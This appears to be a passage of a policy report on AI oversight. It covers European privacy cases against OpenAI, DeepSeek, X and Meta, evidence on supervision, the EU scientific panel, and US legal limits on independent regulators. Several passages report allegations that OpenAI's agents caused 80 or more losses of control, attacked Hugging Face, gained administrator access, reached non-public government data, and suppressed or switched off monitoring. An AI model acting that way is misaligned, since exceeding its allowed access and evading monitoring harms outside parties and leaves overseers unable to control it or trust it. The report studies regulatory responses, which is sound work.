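The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Among other violations, it found that the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and had not run the required campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. If so, a fine that large could have deterred a company from breaking the rules in Italy, provided the company expected to have to pay it.

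OpenAI has not had to pay the fine. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge based the annulment on the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority formally recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had begun formal proceedings. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

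The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and it had sent Ireland only the part of the case about continuing conduct. The judge replied that the GDPR does not distinguish between ended and continuing violations, and that an authority's power to act should not depend on how it classifies each one. Other European data protection authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

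Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, think the ruling could leave nobody able to punish such violations. They doubt that Ireland can act on conduct that ended before OpenAI had any connection with the country. They argue that, under the court's reasoning, a foreign company under investigation in a dozen countries could end every pending case by opening an office in another country shortly before it was fined. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

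By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The temporary ban had changed the product within a month, but three years of formal proceedings had produced no fine that survived in court. The AI Act prevents developers from changing their regulator by opening an office elsewhere, because the European Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

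### DeepSeek, X and Meta

The Garante's next ban had a different result. In late January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before, so the request for information may have prompted its withdrawal, rather than the ban.

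The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the ban the most visible case of an authority reshaping an AI company's business in Europe, because it effectively shut DeepSeek out of the Italian market. But it did not lead DeepSeek to make a list of improvements like OpenAI's. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so people in Italy could still run the model themselves or use it through another company. In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek suspended downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and returned in April with a revised privacy policy. A ban puts the most pressure on a company that wants to return, and DeepSeek evidently thought the Korean market was worth the changes.

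Legal action by Ireland's Data Protection Commission led X to stop using some of its European users' posts to train AI. In May 2024 the company had begun training Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, on those users' public posts. In August the Commission made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI training. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of European posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent in September, and the Commission ended the case.

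X gave up about three months of data without a fine or a ruling on whether it had broken the law. The agreement did not settle whether X could train Grok on European posts from other periods. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into that question, which suggests the practice had continued in some form.

The same authority obtained more from Meta without going to court. In June 2024, after what the Cross-Border Data Forum describes as intensive engagement, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. When Meta began the training almost a year later, in May 2025, it had written clearer notices, made it easier for people to object, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the models' output. It still trained on the posts of adults who did not object, so the regulator did not stop the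 plan but changed how Meta carried it out.

OpenAI, X and Meta each lost time while they argued with regulators. Meta could not train on its European data until it had satisfied the regulator, and OpenAI had no Italian users during its dispute. When a regulator proposes just a fine, the company usually carries on and pays only after the last appeal, so it benefits from delay.

Regulators asked these companies for privacy notices, objection forms and limits on data, which cost little compared with a new model. None of the cases shows whether a developer would accept an order to delay its most valuable product for months, or whether officials would be willing to issue one.

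### Ten years to a fine

Authorities have often taken years to impose fines under the GDPR, which allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with the AI Act's 3% for providers of general-purpose models. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States in June 2013. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over the transfers in May 2023, after two rulings by the EU's highest court. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases sent to Ireland were unresolved.

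Fines are also rare. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that about 1.3% of cases before European authorities ended in a fine. Many complaints are minor or mistaken, so the chance of a fine for a serious violation by a large company is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Many of the largest fines remain uncollected. The Irish authority has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but had collected only about €20 million by early 2026, because it cannot collect a disputed fine until a court confirms it. Courts have also struck down some fines. In March 2026, within days of the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether Amazon was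 at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

Delay makes a fine less of a deterrent even when the company eventually pays. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $386 million today to pay a $1 billion fine in ten years. If the fine has a 50% chance of surviving in court, its expected cost today is $193 million. The managers responsible may also have left the company by then.

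The EU has since adopted time limits that will normally require authorities to finish investigating cross-border GDPR cases within 15 months. The limits apply from 2027 and will not shorten the appeals that follow. Developers will also be able to challenge AI Act fines in the EU's own courts, and one facing a fine of more than a billion euros would have a strong incentive to do so.

### What happened when oversight changed by accident or by lottery

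These European cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the level of oversight generally affects what companies do. Studies from other fields come closer, because each compares companies or officials whose level of scrutiny was changed by an accident or a lottery with similar ones whose scrutiny stayed the same.

In 1983, the US savings regulator accidentally reduced its supervision of institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states when it moved the office responsible for them from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of the office's 48 supervisory staff made the move, and the number of examinations in the region fell by about a third. The office took around two years to rebuild its staff.

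Kandrac and Schlusche found that institutions whose supervisors had left took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. They also grew faster, put more money into risky property loans, and cost the public more when they failed. The 1986 collapse in oil prices would have ruined some Texan lenders anyway, but the risky growth had begun soon after the supervisors left.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began drawing the names of municipalities at random and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors published their findings and passed them to prosecutors and the courts. Because each draw was random, chance alone decided which of the municipalities being audited had been audited before.

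Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found about 8% less corruption in towns that had been audited before than in towns on their first audit (*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, 2018). An audit also made later legal action, such as a conviction or a police operation, about 20% more likely. Voters could punish a corrupt mayor too, but when the researchers modelled mayors' choices, they attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal and other consequences outside elections.

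An 8% reduction leaves most of the corruption in place. The figure is also an average across towns, most of which had been audited only once, often years earlier. Their mayors would face another audit only if their town was drawn again. An AI developer under continuous supervision would be much more likely to be caught breaking the rules.

In Gujarat, more inspections achieved even less. Esther Duflo and her colleagues, who ran the 2013 audit experiment, also worked with the state's pollution regulator to test its own inspections (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They randomly assigned about half of 960 industrial plants to receive extra inspections for two years. These plants were inspected about 3.1 times a year, compared with 1.4 times for the others.

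The regulator found more violations at the plants with extra inspections and sent them more warnings, but it rarely imposed harsher penalties. Slightly more of these plants stayed within the legal limits, but their average pollution did not fall measurably. Officials were already using their own judgement to visit the plants they suspected of polluting most. Because the researchers chose plants at random, most of the extra visits went to moderate polluters, which the regulator rarely punished severely. Duflo and her colleagues estimated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

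The three studies measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable, but the condition for deterrence helps explain why the results differ:

| Study | What changed | What usually followed a bad finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and nearby states, 1983 | About a third fewer examinations and most experienced staff gone | Supervisors pressed managers to change course | More risk-taking and more failures |
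| Brazil, from 2003 | Random audits of towns | Publicity and a higher chance of prosecution | 8% less corruption at the next audit |
| Gujarat, 2018 study | Inspections more than doubled at randomly chosen plants | A warning, unless pollution was extreme | Little change in average pollution |

The extra inspections in Gujarat made plants more likely to be caught, but the expected penalty for most plants stayed close to zero. In Brazil, an audit could lead to a court case against a mayor. The Texan institutions lost supervision that they had had to take seriously. Removing all the supervisors who know a company probably does more harm than adding one more routine visit does good.

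Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so choosing whom to inspect is the easier part. The more useful comparison is with what Gujarat's regulator did after inspections. More evaluations of AI companies will probably change little if regulators usually respond to a bad result with another letter. The AI Office can do much more than send letters, but up to early December it had used only its power to request information.

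### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors with strong powers can also find the right problems and still fail to act in time, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology companies and held their deposits. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

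In November 2021, Federal Reserve supervisors told the bank about six weaknesses in how it prepared for a sudden loss of deposits, yet they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In 2022 they lowered its rating for management and began drafting an agreement that would commit it to improvements, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

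Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have restricted its growth or issued a formal order. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review published seven weeks after the bank failed. It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

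The review traced part of this hesitation to policy. A 2018 law had led the Federal Reserve to loosen its rules for banks of this size. Staff also told the reviewers that senior officials had wanted to reduce the burden on banks, and that they themselves had felt pressure to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The review described the approach as too slow and too dependent on consensus. The review was internal, so its findings are not conclusive, and Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, called for an independent one.

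The failure is a problem for Wills, who models AI regulation on bank supervision. He would give supervisors wide discretion, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had it, and they used it to wait while the bank was profitable and growing and its customers were content. A frontier AI developer would usually look much the same until something went wrong, and its regulator would have much less experience in judging which warnings were serious.

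One remedy is to make some consequences automatic. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to restrict a bank whose capital falls below set levels. This did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because accounting rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of its capital, so it appeared healthy almost until it failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended adding triggers that do not depend on capital, so that regulators would have to act sooner on problems such as poor management.

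An AI law could similarly bar a developer from releasing new models if it had not fixed a serious security flaw within, say, 60 days of the regulator's finding. Officials would no longer have to justify imposing the restriction, only lifting it. But companies would contest each finding much harder, and a cautious official might not record a flaw as serious, to avoid triggering the penalty.

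## Can bodies that may only warn, be heard or sue have influence?

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had recorded its weaknesses long before it failed. US rules keep such findings confidential, so few people outside the bank and its regulators knew how long the problems had gone unfixed. Publishing the findings might have started the run on the bank sooner. But a third party with a right to read them in confidence could have asked why nobody was acting, even without the power to give the bank orders.

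The right to warn, be heard or sue can still matter. If an agency has to answer a warning in writing, an official must defend any decision to do nothing. Hearings and lawsuits put facts on record, where courts, journalists and legislators can use them later. A third party can also disrupt an overly comfortable relationship between a regulator and a company.

### Tripartism

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, developed the last point into a theory in *Tripartism* (1991). In their theory, a regulator and a company deal with each other repeatedly. The company can comply with the law or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible or punish every violation. Both usually do better if the company complies and the regulator is flexible, since constant inspections and lawsuits are expensive. But the long relationship that lets them trust each other also makes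 it easier for the company to capture the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, join the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. A company that wanted officials to overlook a violation would then have to win over the group as well.

Suppose a regulator and the group each have a 30% chance of overlooking a serious violation. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both overlook it is 9%. If the company influences both in the same way, for example by offering their staff better-paid jobs, that chance could be close to 30%.

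Tripartism can fail because a company can capture the third party too. The group may come to value its position more than the public's interest, or may rely on the company for money or information. A group that refuses every compromise can also ruin cooperation that was making the company safer. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the position, so that a group that grows too friendly with the company can lose it.

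This would be harder in frontier AI than in, say, workplace safety, where a union can represent the people at risk. Few groups have the technical knowledge to take over another's role, and many of those that do rely on developers for access to models.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has given a panel of 60 independent experts part of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable terms of two years, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticised the tools used in the OpenAI inquiry, as their candidate for chair. They advise the AI Office, and can also send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 90* set out the procedure:

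1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for the Commission to ask.
2. They gather evidence. To obtain confidential documents from a developer, the member leading the work needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members. The AI Office can still refuse to ask the developer for them.
3. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk.
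4. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
5. The panel sends the AI Office the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
6. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company for corrective measures, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

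The two-week deadline is less strict than it looks because it starts only when the alert is complete. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until the panel provides it. The regulation also requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel, but not when it closes an alert.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to question and evaluate developers without an alert. An alert therefore mainly adds a reason to investigate and a record that most of the panel had warned officials about a model. If officials closed the alert and the model later caused serious harm, that record would make their decision difficult to explain. It would put more pressure on them if it were public. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, apart from confidential material, but does not say explicitly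 whether this covers alerts.

The European Commission had not announced any qualified alert from its scientific panel by early December. The panel may have issued one that was not published, but the Commission's 25 November account of the panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

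So far the panel has had more influence as an adviser. It held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. It then contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The Commission does not say which questions came from the panel, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway.

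The Commission needs this kind of help. Virkkunen, its technology chief, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents but officials still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

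The panel's experts may know more about frontier models than the officials they advise. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, feared in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would make it harder to recruit such experts. Member states had insisted on at least one expert from each country, if a qualified candidate applied, and on reserving four-fifths of the places for Europeans. Zenner wanted people who had tested frontier models independently of the companies that develop them. The European Commission did appoint several, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as well as Miles Brundage, the lead author of the frontier auditing proposal.

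But people with that experience often have ties to the developers. Apollo, for example, is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. The panel's rules forbid members from personally holding developer contracts that could affect their independence, and require them to declare other interests that might appear to compromise it. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a dangerous model.

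### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how much influence a body can have without the power to give orders. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport, and recommends changes for regulators, companies and others to make. It has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and judges that recipients have responded acceptably to roughly four in five.

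That figure probably overstates its influence. It counts a small change to a manual the same as a new system on every aircraft, and it includes changes that took many years. Some recipients would have acted anyway after a fatal crash. Investigators may also avoid recommending changes they expect a regulator to reject.

People usually credit the NTSB's success to the quality of its investigations. It can subpoena records and examine wreckage, and it lets the manufacturer and airline contribute engineers while its own staff write the conclusions. Companies have less reason to withhold information because US law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB also publishes its recommendations, so an official who rejects one knows that reporters and victims' families will bring it up if a similar accident happens.

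Recommendations can produce quick results. In January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. On 11 March, the NTSB called for a ban on helicopters using a nearby route when certain runways were in use. The Secretary of Transportation accepted the recommendation the same day.

More expensive recommendations have taken much longer to be adopted. After fuel vapour exploded in a tank on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the NTSB asked the FAA to require changes that would make vapour in fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA at first considered the equipment too costly and did not issue a final rule until 2008, after its own engineers had developed a cheaper system. The NTSB began recommending automatic systems to stop trains from colliding around 1970. Congress required them only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles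 killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

The FAA may sometimes be right to reject the NTSB's advice. The NTSB has long wanted children under two to have their own seats on aircraft instead of sitting on an adult's lap. The FAA replied that some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and that more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air. The NTSB can speak bluntly because it does not have to weigh such drawbacks, but someone else then has to.

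The table compares an NTSB recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation with a qualified alert.

| | NTSB recommendation | EU qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A board of up to five members | At least 31 of 60 part-time experts |
| How they get evidence | Subpoenas and inspections of their own | The AI Office requests documents for them if it agrees |
| Deadline for a response | 90 days | Two weeks after the alert is complete |
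| Reasons for a refusal | The Secretary must give them | The regulation does not require them |
| Publication | Public | The regulation does not mention it |

The EU could copy some of the NTSB's strengths by publishing the panel's alerts and the AI Office's reasons for closing them, with dangerous details removed, but the panel would still have no investigators. In its inquiry at OpenAI, METR also lacked the NTSB's right to evidence, so it could examine only what the company agreed to provide.

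### Consumer advocates in electricity cases

A right to be heard is stronger when a company needs a decision that officials cannot make without a hearing. In most US states, a private electricity company needs approval from a public commission to raise its rates. It presents evidence of its costs and proposes a return for its shareholders. Most states also have a consumer advocate, a public office with a legal right to represent customers in these cases. The advocate can demand the company's data, question its witnesses, present its own experts and appeal if the commission ignores the evidence.

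Advocates matter because households have little reason to fight a rate case themselves. If a proposed increase would cost a million households $20 a year each, the company would gain $20 million a year and can spend heavily on lawyers and economists to get it. No household has reason to spend more than the $20 a year it would save by stopping the increase. Without an advocate, the commission may hear detailed evidence mainly from the company and its largest industrial customers.

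In a 2002 working paper, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared decisions on electricity rates in states with and without consumer advocates. They later extended this work with Adam Fremeth in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014). They found that commissions tended to allow shareholders lower returns where an advocate took part. For a company with $10 billion of shareholders' capital, even a cut of a tenth of a percentage point in the allowed return saves customers about $10 million a year.

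These studies are weaker evidence than an experiment because states chose whether to create an advocate, and those that did may already have had voters and politicians who wanted tougher regulation. The researchers used statistical controls for such differences, but could not assign advocates at random the way Duflo and her colleagues assigned pollution auditors. The studies also measure companies' returns, a much simpler outcome than safety. A lower return clearly helps customers in the short run, though too low a return could discourage a company from maintaining its network.

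Advocates have sometimes negotiated settlements directly with utilities, as well as arguing before a commission. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found in a 2009 study that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate produced a large share of the state's cuts in electricity rates. The companies were willing to negotiate because the advocate could otherwise fight them in a formal case.

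Since the 1980s, California's utilities commission has also been able to order a company to cover the reasonable costs of a private group that contributes substantially to a decision. This comes close to the competition between groups that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, because a newcomer can recover its costs by contributing something useful. But because the commission decides whose contribution counts, groups have a reason not to annoy it.

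Frontier AI has no equivalent of a rate case. A developer in the United States can usually release a model without asking any official, so a public advocate would have no proceeding to join. If a legislature required licences for the most capable models, it could give an advocate the right to see the safety evidence and object before officials granted a licence.

### How two attorneys general bargained with OpenAI

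In 2025 OpenAI needed the agreement of two state attorneys general, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings, to restructure the business that its non-profit controlled. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit with a mission to develop advanced AI safely for the benefit of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets. According to WTOP, Bonta and Jennings had authority over the change because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and is a Delaware corporation.

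Attorneys general belong to their state's executive branch, but voters elect them in 43 states, including both of these, so a governor there who wanted to protect a local company could not simply dismiss one.

In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general and with non-profit groups, OpenAI dropped its plan to shift more control from the non-profit to the business. It then proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. In September, after reports linking ChatGPT to deaths, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI that its charitable mission obliged it to make AI safe, and that they would enforce that obligation.

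They allowed the restructuring in October 2025, on several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
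- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to how it is governed.

The two attorneys general had influence partly because delay was expensive for OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a planned $40 billion funding round by as much as half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Like the Italian regulator that banned ChatGPT, the officials were holding up something the company wanted soon. They almost certainly changed the outcome, because OpenAI's original plan would have given the non-profit less control. Other critics also opposed that plan, including former employees and Elon Musk, who was suing the company, so the attorneys general do not deserve all the credit.

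It is harder to tell how well OpenAI has kept the conditions. The safety committee still exists, and Transluce is to send the committee the full findings of its assessment. But outsiders have little evidence whether the committee has ever overruled the company's managers. The committee can halt a release, but that power might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded documents from two private groups that had criticised the restructuring, Encode and The Midas Project. The Midas Project's founder said the company wanted all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone and said it needed the documents for its legal dispute with Musk, to find out whether competitors had backed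 the groups. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small group could spend much of its budget answering such a demand, while a public advocate would have government lawyers.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta used a different power after the Hugging Face attack. His office announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

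In the suit, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also says OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

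Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations and penalised both named defendants (the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls), the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. The total could be far larger if each misleading statement counted separately. In a case over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation.

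A court order could affect OpenAI more than the penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, a judge could punish it for contempt.

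Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. According to NPR, he says the company has provided little information beyond the number of incidents and discourages employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. When it received the subpoena, it promised to provide information about the attack and its response. It also told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions.

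No court has decided which account is right. The suit gives the state new ways to find out, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can contest these demands, and a judge may keep much of the evidence confidential.

The investigation has already put one important figure on record. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to 80 or more losses of control. Ten days before Bonta sued, the European Commission was still asking the company how many incidents there had been. A state attorney general's office therefore seems to have obtained a figure that Europe's specialised AI regulator lacked, though OpenAI may have given it to the Commission since.

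But suing can also make companies more secretive. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A company that expects an attorney general to quote its next report may publish less, or ask lawyers to remove the most useful parts. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem only for incidents that the law clearly covers.

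Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco companies in 1994, and most states did not settle until 1998. By the time a judge rules on OpenAI's 2026 testing, the company will probably have replaced the models and the test systems. An early settlement or a temporary order could bring changes sooner.

### Legislatures that summon witnesses

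Legislatures can investigate without proving that a company broke the law. Their committees can call executives to answer questions in public, and may learn things that help them write a better law. But they have limited power over foreign companies. According to the California complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia's parliament can jail a witness for up to six months for refusing a summons, and can fine a company up to A$25,000, which OpenAI earns in about ten seconds. It has no practical way to make an executive travel from San Francisco.

 

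A committee can do more when someone who has the evidence enters its jurisdiction. In November 2018 a British parliamentary committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a small software company had obtained in a US lawsuit. When the company's founder visited London, the committee ordered him to hand them over, and it published about 250 pages the following month. Mark Zuckerberg had refused to appear before the same committee, even when legislators from eight other countries joined its hearing.

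### A right to sue that officials rarely use

An official with the right to sue may almost never use it. Under a 1974 law, the US Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office and works for Congress, can sue if the president unlawfully withholds money that Congress has told the government to spend. The Comptroller General has done so once, in 1975, over $264 million for housing. The Ford administration released the money before the court ruled, so the threat of a judgment may have been enough to make it act.

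In 2025 the office found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money from several programmes, but it did not sue that year. Suing was risky because some lawyers doubt that the constitution lets an official who works for Congress sue the executive, and a defeat could end the office's power to sue. The office had also lost an earlier case. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and in 2002 a judge ruled that the Comptroller General lacked standing.

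In September 2025, the Supreme Court indicated in an emergency order that the 1974 law probably prevented aid groups from bringing their own lawsuits over withheld funds. Illinois's AI law similarly lets only the attorney general sue. If a future attorney general considered a case too risky or unpopular, an auditor's report of a serious violation could go unanswered.

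## Can an overseer stay independent of government and industry?

If the officials who can sue or issue orders choose not to, an overseer outside their control might still act. But the US Constitution makes it hard to give such an overseer real power at the federal level. It vests "the executive Power" in the president, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covers most of what a regulator does.

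### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* to limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy disagreements, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's. By 2026 more than two dozen federal agencies had similar removal protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Under the 1935 ruling, Congress could have created an AI commission whose members the president could not dismiss over a disagreement.

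Congress cannot avoid the problem by controlling the overseer itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, decide how much to cut from each federal programme and required the president to order those cuts. The Court ruled that an officer whom Congress can remove, as it can the Comptroller General, may not carry out the laws. An AI inspectorate that worked for Congress could therefore study developers and report on them, but could not order one to withdraw a model.

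Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose independence from government the Supreme Court reduced in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010). Congress set up the PCAOB as a private non-profit corporation, which lets it pay far more than the government does. The SEC appointed the board's members and could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, while the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The justices ruled that this double protection left the president with too little control. They let the board continue but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will. In 2025 the SEC's new chair asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did.

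Both sides in that case agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, regardless of what Congress had called it. An AI body with government-appointed members and legal power to punish auditors would probably count as part of the government too. A body founded by auditors and companies might not, but it would have no power over an auditor who refused to join.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Court ruled against her six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, or sues them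 in federal court. Officials who do these things act for the president, he reasoned, so the president must be able to dismiss them.

Roberts also argued on practical grounds that an agency independent of the president tends to become more dependent on Congress, and that voters cannot tell whom to blame when it does badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but saw a danger in the result, because Congress has also let these agencies make law and judge disputes. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* quotes his warning that giving the president so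 much power "invites real risks". A powerful AI regulator would add to those risks, since a president who controlled it could influence which companies may release models.

On the same day, the justices preserved the Federal Reserve's protection, ruling 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in office while her case continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts as writing that a ruling against her would turn protection from dismissal without cause "into little more than at-will employment". Roberts distinguishes the Federal Reserve from other agencies because it follows a tradition going back to the country's first national banks, a history that an AI regulator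 lacks.

### What Congress could still create

An AI regulator with powers like those of the EU's AI Office would investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines, so a president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The table shows the main alternatives for a federal overseer.

| Design | Who could dismiss its leaders | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or commission | The president | Make rules, order a halt, fine and sue |
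| Board under another agency, like the PCAOB | That agency's heads, whom the president can probably dismiss | Inspect and punish, subject to the agency's approval |
| Office that works for Congress | Congress | Investigate and report |
| Licensed private auditors | Their own owners or directors | Examine a developer and report, leaving orders to an official |

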